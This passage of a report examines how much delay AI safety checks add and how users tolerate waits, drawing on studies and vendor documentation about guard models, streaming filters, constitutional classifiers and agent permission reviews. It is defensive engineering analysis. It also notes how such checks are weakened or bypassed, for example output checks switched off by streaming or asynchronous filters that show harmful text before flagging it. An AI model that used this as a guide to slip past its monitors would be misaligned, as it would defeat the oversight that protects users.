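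The effect of congestion also depends on the model. For GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the data, congestion reduced continuation by 1.9 points per step. For GPT-4-class models, Chen and colleagues could not detect an effect. They estimated a rise of 1.3 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 4. People may be more willing to wait for a better model, just as video viewers were more patient with longer videos. But the two groups of models also had different users at different times, and the GPT-4 estimate doesn't rule out a real loss. The newer models are more relevant to decisions about current assistants, so the best evidence on everyday use is inconclusive.

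The drop also follows a different pattern from the French one. Continuation fell by 1.4 points between the fastest tenth of replies and the second-fastest, and by only 2.2 points between the fastest tenth and the slowest. A small delay may therefore reduce continuation more on a service that usually answers within seconds than on one where people expect to wait half a minute. But WildChat recorded times only to the nearest second, so its data can't show the effect of an extra half second.

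### Spoken conversation

Speech leaves less room for delay. In conversation, the most common gap between speakers is at most 0.2 seconds, according to research cited in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026). Developers of voice agents often aim for a similar delay. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, sets a target of about half a second for the model's first token and describes this as a practical compromise, not a biological constant.

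Actual voice agents are much slower. Popoca Moran and colleagues tested three that negotiate freight prices by phone, and the median wait for a proper reply was between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds. The wait grew by about a second when the agent had to use a tool, such as one that checks a price against a limit. A safety check would add to these waits. The caller was a computer playing recordings, so the tests couldn't measure how much more delay a person would accept before getting annoyed or hanging up.

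Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) tested people's reactions to delayed replies in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*. Their 54 participants wore virtual reality headsets and talked to nine characters, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, some characters stood silently, some had a loading icon and a sound, and others made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

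With silent characters, a 6.5-second delay made people feel less engaged and more uncomfortable than a 1.5-second delay. They also thought the character less competent and were less willing to talk to it again. When participants later picked the character they had liked least, 33 of the 54 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds, compared with about 18 expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the experience gets worse beyond 4 seconds, but they compared only three delays, so they could not tell whether there is a threshold at 4 seconds or a steady decline that begins earlier.

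The gestures and murmurs made characters seem quicker at the two longer delays, but they did not reliably improve engagement or the overall impression. The loading icon made no significant difference. *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) compared these cues separately in a smaller test, in which 18 people talked to a virtual friend who always took about 2 seconds to reply. Thinking gestures made the friend seem more alive than a spinning icon or random murmurs did. Arora and colleagues argue that a spinning icon is harmful because it reminds people that they are talking to a machine. However, gestures did not significantly outperform doing nothing, and phone agents cannot use them because callers cannot see them.

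### Code suggestions while typing

Some coding assistants suggest the next piece of code as a developer types, so the developer has not asked for a suggestion and is not waiting for one. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024), a paper by Meta engineers, explains that a long suggestion can take a few seconds to generate, and the next keystroke may dismiss it before the developer sees it. A slow safety check would then waste the suggestion without making the developer impatient.

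*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), an earlier Meta paper, reports the clearest limit. Developers were content when suggestions arrived within 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and did not want to wait more than 1 second. They also accepted fewer suggestions as delays grew, but the slower suggestions may also have been longer or harder ones. The evidence is feedback and observations from one company.

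Developers can be willing to wait longer for a better suggestion. When Meta introduced multi-line suggestions, they were slower and developers saw fewer of them. They made up only 16 percent of the suggestions displayed but 42 percent of the characters developers accepted. Meta's engineers had also worked to make them faster, so the result does not show that speed was unimportant.

Some delays even help users. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a test of holding suggestions back until a developer was likely to have stopped typing. Developers accepted 4.9 percent of suggestions with no added delay, 15.4 percent with a fixed delay, and 18.6 percent with a delay that varied between 0.8 and 1.6 seconds depending on how often they had been accepting suggestions. Only nine developers used the tool regularly. Most were new to such tools and they tried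 the three versions one after another, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The percentages also don't show how many suggestions the tool made. The paper reports that server load fell by 75 percent. If that means the tool made a quarter as many suggestions, developers accepted about the same number in total as before.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft merged two of the three models behind Copilot's suggestions. In a controlled experiment, suggestions appeared 6.77 percent sooner, with no significant worsening in the numbers that developers accepted or dismissed. Because the model changed along with the speed, the experiment does not show how developers would respond to a change in delay alone.

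Coding agents work through a task on their own for minutes or hours. Tan and colleagues suggest that for such delegated work, the length of a delay may matter less than how it is scheduled and shown to the user. This is plausible, since a developer can do something else in the meantime, but no published experiment appears to have tested it.

### Why the results differ

A 6.5-second pause made Maslych's characters less likeable, while a 9-second pause made Tan's chatbot seem slightly more thoughtful. Part of the reason is that Maslych's characters spoke, and a silent face is more awkward than a blinking cursor. Maslych's participants also each met both fast and slow characters in the same session, whereas Tan's each experienced only one speed and couldn't tell that other people got answers sooner. When a company adds a safety check to an existing assistant, users remember how fast it used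 to be, so Tan's result probably understates how much they would mind the delay.

It also matters which part of the wait grows. *Andes* (2024), a paper on scheduling chatbot requests, argues that once an answer is streaming, users gain nothing from text that arrives faster than they can read. By that reasoning, an output classifier could slow the stream a little without bothering anyone, as long as the text stayed ahead of the reader. An input classifier that delays the first token leaves the user with nothing to read in the meantime. Tan's experiment is more relevant to that case because it changed only the time before the first token. Chen's figures cover the entire time to the last word, so they cannot show whether a second added before the first word has a larger effect than a second spread across the answer.

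What people see during the wait may change how they judge it. On compar:IA, visitors could read one answer while the other was still arriving, and some models displayed their reasoning above the answer. Tan and colleagues deliberately left out any message explaining the delay, but they cite research in which a line such as "Analyzing your request..." made people trust a system more. A truthful notice that a safety check is running might do the same. Tan and colleagues warn against companies slowing answers to make a model look as if it is thinking harder than it is.

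The freedom to leave may explain less of the disagreement than it seems to. Chen's users could leave at any time and Tan's had a payment to earn, but Tan's experiment would have missed effects as small as those Chen and colleagues found anyway. A fall of 1.3 points from 23.1 percent is a relative drop of about 6 percent, and the smallest difference Tan's comparison could have detected was about two and a half times as large. The two sets of results are compatible, since a longer wait may slightly reduce how much people use a chatbot without bothering most of them.

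### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have counted how many people give up before a chatbot's first token, as Krishnan and Sitaraman did for video. The French and WildChat records time only answers that arrived in full, so they omit anyone who closed the page while the screen was still blank. *Should I Give Up Now?* (2024) examines why software developers abandon ChatGPT, but it relates their decisions to factors such as how helpful the answers were and how many prompts they had sent, not to waiting time.

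A chatbot company could fill this gap if its logs recorded when a user sends a prompt, when the first token appears, and when the user cancels or closes the page. Until a company publishes such figures, estimates of users' patience have to rely on the evidence in the table.

| Product | Delay | What happened | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot, before the first token | 2, 9 or 20 seconds | Tan and colleagues found no change in behaviour, and slightly lower ratings for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds | Abandonment rate at any delay |
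| Text chatbot, whole answer | Medians of 20 seconds (compar:IA) and 6 seconds (WildChat) | Chen and colleagues found about 1.3 points fewer follow-up questions per doubling on compar:IA, and a loss on WildChat that they could not detect for GPT-4-class models | People who quit before the answer is complete, or move to a rival |
| Spoken agent in virtual reality | 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds | Maslych and colleagues found worse ratings and less willingness to talk again at 6.5 seconds | Behaviour of people free to walk away |
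| Phone agent | Medians of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds | Popoca Moran and colleagues used a simulated caller | Any measure of tolerance, including how often callers hang up |
| Code suggestions while typing | 0.3 seconds to more than 1 second | Meta's developers were content with 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and objected beyond 1 second | Randomised tests of delays between 0.5 and 2 seconds on a large product |
| Coding agent | Minutes or hours | No evidence | Any measure of tolerance |

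## Measuring the time a safety check adds

Published figures for the time a safety check adds range from a tenth of a millisecond to more than a second. Some checks are faster than others, but much of the variation comes from differences in what the developers timed.

### How to run the test

The most direct method is to send the same requests through a system with the check on and with it off, and compare the response times. The tester should record the time to both the first and last tokens, since some checks delay only the later text.

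*PGuard* (2026) presents a check that works inside the language model itself and describes a careful test of how much time it adds. The developers ran the model with and without the check on the same machine, alternating the order over four rounds. Alternating keeps any drift in the server's speed from looking like an effect of the check. They kept eight requests running at a time, so the machine was under some load.

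The test prompts should be harmless, as they are in *ADTGuard* (2026). When a check blocks a request, the answer ends early, so a test full of harmful prompts can make a slow check look fast. *ADTGuard* tests one request at a time and leaves out network time, so its results can be used to compare two designs but not to predict how long users will wait.

The test should cover tail latency too. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests small classifiers that convert a prompt into a list of numbers and use those numbers to label it. One had a median time of 41 milliseconds but a 99th-percentile time of 326 milliseconds, about eight times as long.

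Load matters because requests queue. In the simplest model of a queue, where one server handles requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from arrival to completion is:

Time = *S* / (1 − *u*)

*S* is the average time the server needs for one request, and *u* is the share of time the server is busy. A check that needs 0.1 seconds of server time takes 0.2 seconds on average, including the wait, when the server is busy half the time, and a full second when it is busy 90 percent of the time. AI servers process many requests together, so they don't follow this formula exactly, but their delays also rise steeply near full capacity. A check timed on an idle machine may be several times slower at the busiest hour of the day.

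A company can also run a check in shadow mode, where it examines real traffic but blocks nothing. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this with checks on its AI agents. In shadow mode, a company can measure how long a check takes on real requests and how many it would block, but not how users react to the delay, because nobody waits for the result. To measure users' reactions, it has to turn the check on for a random group of them, as Google did with its search delays.

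### When several checks run

When safety checks run one after another, their delays add up. If three checks take 40, 120 and 500 milliseconds, the user waits 660 milliseconds. If they all start together and there is enough computing power, the user waits only for the slowest check, which takes 500 milliseconds.

Delays also add up when one check runs many times. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that examines an answer in passages of about 10 tokens and takes 36 milliseconds to check each one. When the model stopped writing during every check, 16 checks added 576 milliseconds. Most of that delay disappears if the model keeps writing during the checks.

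A guard that labels every token has to work at least as fast as the model writes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) timed a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) at 9.8 milliseconds per token, and a guard of the same size at 9.5 milliseconds per decision, so the guard barely kept up. A guard that needed 12 milliseconds would fall 2.2 milliseconds further behind with every token, or 1.1 seconds over 500 tokens.

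Running checks in parallel saves less time than their averages suggest, because the user waits for whichever check is slowest on that request. Suppose two checks each take 0.1 seconds nine times out of ten and 0.5 seconds the tenth time. Each averages 0.14 seconds, so running them one after the other takes 0.28 seconds on average. If they run in parallel and their slow cases are unrelated, at least one is slow on 19 percent of requests, and the average wait is 0.176 seconds rather than 0.14. Adding more parallel checks makes a slow case more likely.

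NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports on the company's own safety products. NVIDIA used 215 conversations to test a chatbot that answers questions about a company, adding checks step by step.

| Checks in use | Average time | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.97 s |
| Content of prompt and answer | 1.29 s | 1.38 s |
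| The same, plus detection of attempts to bypass the rules | 1.36 s | 1.45 s |
| The same, plus a check that the prompt is on topic | 1.44 s | 1.66 s |

All the checks together added 0.53 seconds to the average, an increase of 58 percent, and 0.69 seconds to the 95th percentile. Detection of policy violations rose from 75 to 98.9 percent.

NVIDIA concludes that the first layer of checks causes most of the delay and further layers add little. But the first layer contained two checks, one on the prompt and one on the answer, while each later layer added only a check on the prompt. The results therefore don't show that another check on the answer would add little delay. The chatbot was also supposed to refuse some of the test conversations. If the system stopped those before the main model ran, they took less time than a normal answer, so the averages understate the delay for harmless requests.

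### Why similar guard models have such different times

Many companies use guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Reported times for guard models of up to 8 billion parameters differ by a factor of about 300, depending on what the tester timed.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) submitted all its test prompts to the guard together and divided the total time by the number of prompts. *RealGuard* (2026) gives the average time a model took to label one input. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, a help page for customers who route AI traffic through its network, gives the typical delay from running Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model. Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, ran a Qwen guard model on a rented server and timed its replies to single requests.

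| Guard model | Time per check | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.7 ms | Share of one large batch (*Paved with True Intents*) |
| 1, 3 and 8 billion | 29, 50 and 68 ms | Labelling one input (*RealGuard*) |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | About 500 ms | Delay added to a customer's request (Cloudflare's own figure) |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 1.02 to 1.18 s | Request to a rented server and reply (Arora) |
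| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 1.39 to 1.42 s | Request to a rented server and reply (Arora) |

The batch figure helps a company work out how many servers it needs, but it doesn't measure how long any user waits. A server that finishes 1,000 prompts in 4.7 seconds averages 4.7 milliseconds per prompt, even if every user waits several seconds for a result.

In Arora's test, the smallest guard took the most time relative to its size. The 4-billion-parameter version is almost seven times as large as the 0.6-billion one, but took only 0.24 to 0.37 seconds longer. A more powerful chip did not shorten the delay either. This suggests that most of the delay came from the network and the hosting service, not the model's calculations. By comparison, *Predict, Don't React* timed a 0.6-billion-parameter guard at 4.3 milliseconds for each token it labelled.

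Arora concluded that a delay of 1 to 1.5 seconds is hard to justify for most products, because current chatbots already have safety training. This is a small example of the impatience argument, but better hosting could probably reduce the delay. Arora's server also took 19 to 39 seconds to start after being idle. On a service with little traffic, this startup delay could affect users far more often than one would expect from a busy company's tests.

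Cloudflare's figure of half a second does not include the larger delay from losing streaming, which its checks do not support. In the earlier email example, the first word would appear after more than 12 seconds instead of about 2. Cloudflare also warns that long texts take longer to check, because its system divides them into pieces and checks each one.

Guards that check an answer as it streams can lose some accuracy because they must judge it before it is complete. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the smallest streaming version an average score of 79.2 out of 100 on English answers, compared with 82.0 for the same-size version that reads complete answers.

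A guard that explains its decisions takes longer. In *RealGuard*, writing an explanation added 218 to 245 milliseconds, several times as long as labelling alone. *Protect* (2025) describes a guard that avoids making the user wait for the explanation by giving its label first and writing the explanation afterwards for the company's records.

The slowest automated checks write out their reasoning before they decide. GuardReasoner, a guard with 8 billion parameters tested in *Paved with True Intents*, writes an average of 286 tokens per prompt. At the 9.8 milliseconds per token that *Predict, Don't React* measured for a model of that size, one decision would take about 2.8 seconds, compared with the 32 milliseconds listed in the batch test. A large general-purpose model used as the judge also has to reason first, which can take much longer. Pal and colleagues wanted to avoid large reasoning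 models at Uber because of this delay, since the user waits for one check before the agent starts and another before the response appears.

### Anthropic's classifiers and the missing seconds

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented checks on a major chatbot. They are meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company has since greatly reduced the computing power they need.

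*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of a system that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, both versions of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. One read the prompt, and the other read the answer as it appeared, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Sharma and colleagues wanted a design that preserved streaming and didn't increase the time to first token.

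"Constitutional Classifiers" estimated that its classifiers increased computation by 23.7 percent. This estimate is based on the cost of processing tokens in a sample of Claude's traffic and assumes efficient software. It does not measure time. Waits could grow by much less than 23.7 percent if the classifiers ran on their own machines, or by more if they shared busy machines with the main model and lengthened the queue.

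The classifiers also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced the computing power the system needed. Anthropic first had a single classifier read each answer together with its prompt, since an answer can look harmless out of context. This improved protection but increased the classifiers' use of computing power by half.

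They then built a cascade, putting a small classifier that needed about a third as much computation in front of the main one. The small classifier examined all traffic and passed on about 10 percent. If running the main classifier on everything takes 1 unit of computation, the small one takes 0.33 units and the cases it passes on take another 0.10. The small classifier therefore accounted for about 77 percent of the cascade's computation, so further savings had to come mainly from that stage. Together with newer models and better software, the cascade reduced computation by a factor of 5.4.

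For the final version, the team replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes many internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the text is harmful. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

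The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger further checking. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

Anthropic ran this version in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic on for further checking, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1 percent if the system guards Claude Opus 4. That is consistent with the paper's finding that the new system uses 3.5 percent as much computation as the older design. The older design added 23.7 percent, and 3.5 percent of that is about 0.8 percent.

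The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87 percent, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, but the earlier figure came from a small sample and a different test. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs on production traffic, the older one refused 0.073 percent of requests and the new one 0.050 percent, a drop of about a third.

Cunningham and colleagues report no latency figure, but their escalation rate shows that a company would need to check the 95th percentile of the added wait. Suppose the second classifier makes a user wait half a second whenever the probe calls on it. The median added wait would be zero, and the average would be less than 0.03 seconds. But the 95th percentile would be the full half second, because the classifier runs on 5.5 percent of traffic, or more than 1 request in 20.

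*PGuard* reports the kind of timing that is missing here for a similar method, which also reads the main model's activations but does not pass suspicious cases to a second classifier. Across three models and prompts of up to 8,192 tokens, the check added at most 3.56 percent to the time to first token and at most 3.07 percent to the time for each later token. If those percentages applied to the email example, the first word would arrive 0.07 seconds later and the last about 0.4 seconds later. On tests of harmful answers, one version of PGuard scored 0.858 out of 1, close to the 0.866 of a separate guard model of the same size. So a check can add little delay and still be nearly as accurate as a separate guard model, at least on standard tests.

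### The model's own delay

A half-second check lengthens a fast model's response time considerably but makes little difference to a slow model's. Many current models reason before they answer, and developers can set how much effort the models put in. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* reports how long GPT-5 took to begin answering a short physics question at each setting. The last column shows how much a half-second check would add.

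| Reasoning effort | Median time to first token | Increase from a 0.5-second check |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.9 s | 56% |
| Low | 5.3 s | 9% |
| Medium | 9.4 s | 5% |
| High | 22.3 s | 2% |

At medium and high effort, the increase is smaller than the 10 to 15 percent difference that people could reliably detect in the laboratory tests Miller cited. People would probably notice the increase at minimal effort. Developers choose minimal effort when speed matters most, so the pressure to cut a slow check is likely to be greatest in products such as voice agents.

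Response times also vary from one request to the next. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) reports response times for two newer models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in a chat window. With streaming, the first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds. The 95th percentile ranged from 0.67 to 20.3 seconds, depending on the model, the device and the number of chats running at once. In the slowest condition, 1 request in 20 took more than 20 seconds to show any text, even without a safety check.

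This variation makes it harder to measure how much time a check adds. A common rule for comparing two averages is that each group needs about 16 × (*σ*/*d*)² requests, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the waits and *d* is the difference the tester wants to detect. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If waits have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, a tester who wants to detect a half-second difference needs about 1,600 requests with the check and 1,600 without it. A trial with a few dozen prompts could easily miss the delay or exaggerate it.

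### Checks on an agent's actions

An agent may edit files, run commands and search the web hundreds of times in one task. A check that takes 0.3 seconds before each of 200 actions adds a minute. That lengthens an hour-long task by less than 2 percent, but a five-minute task by 20 percent.

A developer estimating such a total should use the average time per check, not the median, because the total includes the slow cases. The Reflex-Guard classifier with a median of 41 milliseconds had an average of 53, so 200 checks would take 10.6 seconds rather than the 8.2 calculated from the median. Simple rules are much faster. Those in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), which repair an agent's faulty tool calls and search its prompts for sensitive text, averaged less than 0.3 milliseconds per call, so 200 calls would add less than a tenth of a second.

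In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops and asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead. When auto mode launched in March 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the reviewer appeared to be Claude Sonnet 4.6, a full-sized language model rather than a small classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that some actions skip this review, so the total delay depends on how many actions the model reviews.

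Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the review may slightly increase the cost and delay of an agent's actions, but doesn't give the delay in seconds. The review also uses extra tokens. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on most plans for these tokens, though those users still bear the delay.

Approval prompts can take much longer. If 50 of the agent's 200 actions need approval and the user answers each prompt in 5 seconds, the prompts add more than 4 minutes. If the user is at lunch, a single prompt can stop the work for an hour. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. That figure doesn't measure how much sooner tasks finish.

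In Anthropic's tests, asking users for permission was slower than auto mode and stopped fewer dangerous commands. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

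The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that frequent prompts wear down people's attention. Users also start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips most of the prompts. This is good evidence that people will turn off a check that keeps interrupting them, but weaker evidence about how they would treat a check that takes a fraction of a second and requires no action.

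Review by a company's own staff can take longer still. Companies rarely publish how long such cases wait, but the queue formula gives a rough estimate. If a reviewer needs 5 minutes per case and is busy 90 percent of the time, a case takes 50 minutes on average, including the wait. Hiring enough reviewers to keep each one busy only half the time would cut the average to 10 minutes, but the company would also be paying them for their idle time. These averages apply only during working hours. If nobody works at weekends, a case that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday.

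## Where to run a check so that users wait less

The same classifier can delay the first word of an answer by ten seconds or not at all, depending on where a company runs it. Suppose a model takes 1 second to start and then writes 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second, finishing at second 11, and the classifier takes 0.3 seconds to check text of any length. To compare protection as well as delay, suppose also that some answers are harmful only from token 101 onwards, and that the classifier always detects the harm when it receives that part of the text.

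### Checking the prompt

If the classifier reads the prompt before the model starts, the first word appears at 1.3 seconds and the last at 11.3. Starting both at the same time removes the classifier's delay, because it finishes 0.7 seconds before the model produces its first word. On this timeline, any prompt check that takes less than a second adds no wait. A check that took 1.5 seconds would either delay the first word by half a second or let the user see 25 tokens before the response is blocked.

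In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the guard and the model receive the prompt at the same time. TrueFoundry, whose gateway passes requests between a company's software and its AI models, also runs the check alongside the model and cancels the model's work if the prompt fails. The company pays for the computation done before the cancellation, but the waste is tiny if it blocks one prompt in a thousand.

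Running the check alongside the model is riskier when the model can act. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, prompt checks run alongside the agent by default, so the agent may already have used tools by the time a check blocks the request. Developers can make the agent wait for the check instead, which adds 0.3 seconds here.

A prompt check can't catch harm that appears only in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer starts giving instructions for making the chemical after several paragraphs. On the timeline, the user would see all 400 harmful tokens.

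### Holding the answer back

A company can hold the whole answer until the classifier has read it, but then users see nothing for 11.3 seconds. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* calls this the default in OpenAI's library of ready-made checks and recommends it where compliance is critical.

Releasing the answer in chunks is much faster. With 50-token chunks, the model finishes the first chunk at second 2 and the user sees it at 2.3. The model keeps writing during each check, so the last chunk appears at 11.3. The user waits 1.3 seconds longer for the first word but only 0.3 seconds longer for the last. The classifier blocks the chunk that starts at token 101, so the user never sees the harmful text.

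For a chunk of *n* tokens, the first word appears after:

1 + *n*/50 + 0.3 seconds

Smaller chunks therefore appear sooner, but they give the classifier less context. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts, and warns that 128-token chunks can miss violations that span two chunks. NVIDIA's software reduces this problem by rereading the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. With 200-token chunks, the first word on the timeline would appear at 5.3 seconds.

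Chunks can also be too small for the classifier to keep up. The model writes 15 tokens in the 0.3 seconds a check takes, so the classifier falls behind if it checks smaller chunks one at a time. Agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, check every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, or about 12 tokens at roughly four characters per token. A 500-token answer would need about 40 checks. If each took 0.3 seconds, the last would finish after more than 13 seconds, so chunks that small need a faster classifier.

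*SentGuard* describes a guard fast enough to release answers sentence by sentence. In a simulation using recorded answers, the guard delayed the end of an answer by 36 milliseconds when the model wrote 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote faster than the guard could check, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures leave out the wait for the first sentence, which adds 0.2 seconds if the model writes 50 tokens a second and the sentence is 10 tokens long.

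The guard caught 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within two sentences, but wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe ones. The test sets focus on sensitive subjects, so the error rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower. Even so, a company using such a guard would have to worry more about false refusals than delay.

The two large cloud services hold text back for checking unless the customer chooses otherwise. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, normally releases text in chunks that have passed its filters (*Content streaming*). The default for streamed answers on AWS's Bedrock is similar (*Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*).

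### Checking every token

Running the 0.3-second classifier again for each of 500 tokens would take 150 seconds. Guards designed to check every token reuse their calculations from the earlier text and process only the newest token. The guard in *ADTGuard* adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token. On the timeline, the first word would still appear at about 1 second and the last at about 12.2 seconds. Text would arrive at 45 tokens a second instead of 50, which is still much faster than people read.

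Lenin and colleagues built a guard that scores one token while the model writes the next. Each scoring step takes 23.7 milliseconds, which they report as 0.37 milliseconds per token because the step is shared among 64 answers. The model on the timeline writes a token every 20 milliseconds, so the guard would fall behind and finish 1.85 seconds late unless it scored several tokens in one step.

Judging unfinished text also causes new mistakes. A guard may stop a harmless answer because its opening looks suspicious, or it may wait for more evidence while the user reads harmful text. The first version of Lenin's guard mostly judged the prompt and ignored the answer. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, it classified both correctly in only 13.9 percent of pairs. In its training data, 98 percent of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so it had few examples from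 which to learn when an answer turns harmful.

Further training, with many answers that turned harmful partway through, raised the guard's average score on six tests from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100. It still missed 30 percent of the harmful answers in one of those tests, so a guard that keeps up with the model can still miss many harmful answers.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a related fault in existing products, which apply classifiers trained on complete answers to fragments. Its remedy is a training set of 29,000 answers with a label for every token. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* instead forecasts whether an unfinished answer will become harmful, so it could stop the example answer before token 101. But it may also stop an answer because it forecasts harmful text that the model would not have written.

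### Checking text already on the screen

With an asynchronous check, the first word appears at 1 second and the last at 11 seconds, the same as with no check. If the classifier reads the answer in 50-token passages, it receives tokens 101 to 150 at 4 seconds and flags them at 4.3 seconds. By then the screen shows 165 tokens, 65 of them harmful. If the classifier waits for the complete answer, the user sees all 400 harmful tokens before the company can withdraw them.

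Azure OpenAI offers this option under the name Asynchronous Filter. Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation, or roughly 250 tokens, which is 5 seconds of writing on the timeline. Microsoft describes the option as a trade-off against safety. It suggests the option for internal development tools but recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. The customer's software has to remove any flagged text that users have already seen. Microsoft's copyright commitment may also not cover material that the filter flags late.

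Bedrock has an asynchronous mode too. AWS warns that users may see inappropriate text before the scan finishes and Bedrock blocks the rest. This mode can't mask sensitive information, because masking has to happen before the text leaves the server.

Unlike the cloud services, NVIDIA by default shows each chunk of a streamed answer before checking it, according to its *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. With the default 200-token chunks, 115 harmful tokens would be on the screen before the answer was blocked. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that streaming cut the average wait for the first token from 3.68 seconds to 0.55 in a test of 20 requests. That test also showed text before checking it, so it doesn't measure how much time streaming would save if users saw only checked text.

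Developers can weaken a check while trying to fix something else. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the developer toolkit AI SDK, covers streaming from Azure that is slow and arrives in big chunks. It repeats other users' advice to switch to the Asynchronous Filter.

Turning on streaming can disable the output check. TrueFoundry does not apply output checks to streamed answers. Portkey, another gateway, runs them after the answer is complete and only reports the result, so the customer's software has to act on it. Cloudflare's handling depends on which web address the developer uses. With one, Cloudflare lets the streamed answer through and logs any violation, while with the other it holds the complete answer and sends it in one piece.

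While streaming an answer in blocking mode, Cisco's gateway uses a weaker check that looks only for fixed patterns, instead of calling its slower AI judge. It holds the first 1,024 bytes and then scans after every 500 characters or so.

### Slower checks for a few users

A company can also reserve the long wait for users it already suspects. OpenAI does this for developers who build products on its models. If a user may be breaking its rules, OpenAI can delay streaming the answer while it runs additional checks, and streaming begins only if the answer passes. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the wait.

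On the timeline, if the additional check had to read the complete answer, a user whose request looked suspicious would wait 11.3 seconds for the first word, and everyone else would wait 1 second. If 1 percent of requests looked suspicious, the average wait would rise by only about 0.1 seconds.

Running slower checks only on suspicious users depends on suspecting the right people. Someone making a first dangerous request gets the fast service, and an honest biologist may get the slow one. OpenAI currently applies its restrictions to suspicious biological and chemical activity, and it runs a special access programme for legitimate work in the life sciences. It also asks developers to send a coded identifier for each user, so that it can act against one person instead of everyone who uses the product.

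The table gives the waits for a harmless answer and the number of harmful tokens a user would see if an answer turned harmful at token 101.

| Where the check runs | First word | Last word | Harmful tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1.0 s | 11.0 s | 400 |
| On the prompt, before the model starts | 1.3 s | 11.3 s | 0 if the prompt reveals the harm, otherwise 400 |
| On the prompt, alongside the model | 1.0 s | 11.0 s | 0 if the prompt reveals the harm, otherwise 400 |
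| On the whole answer, before display | 11.3 s | 11.3 s | 0 |
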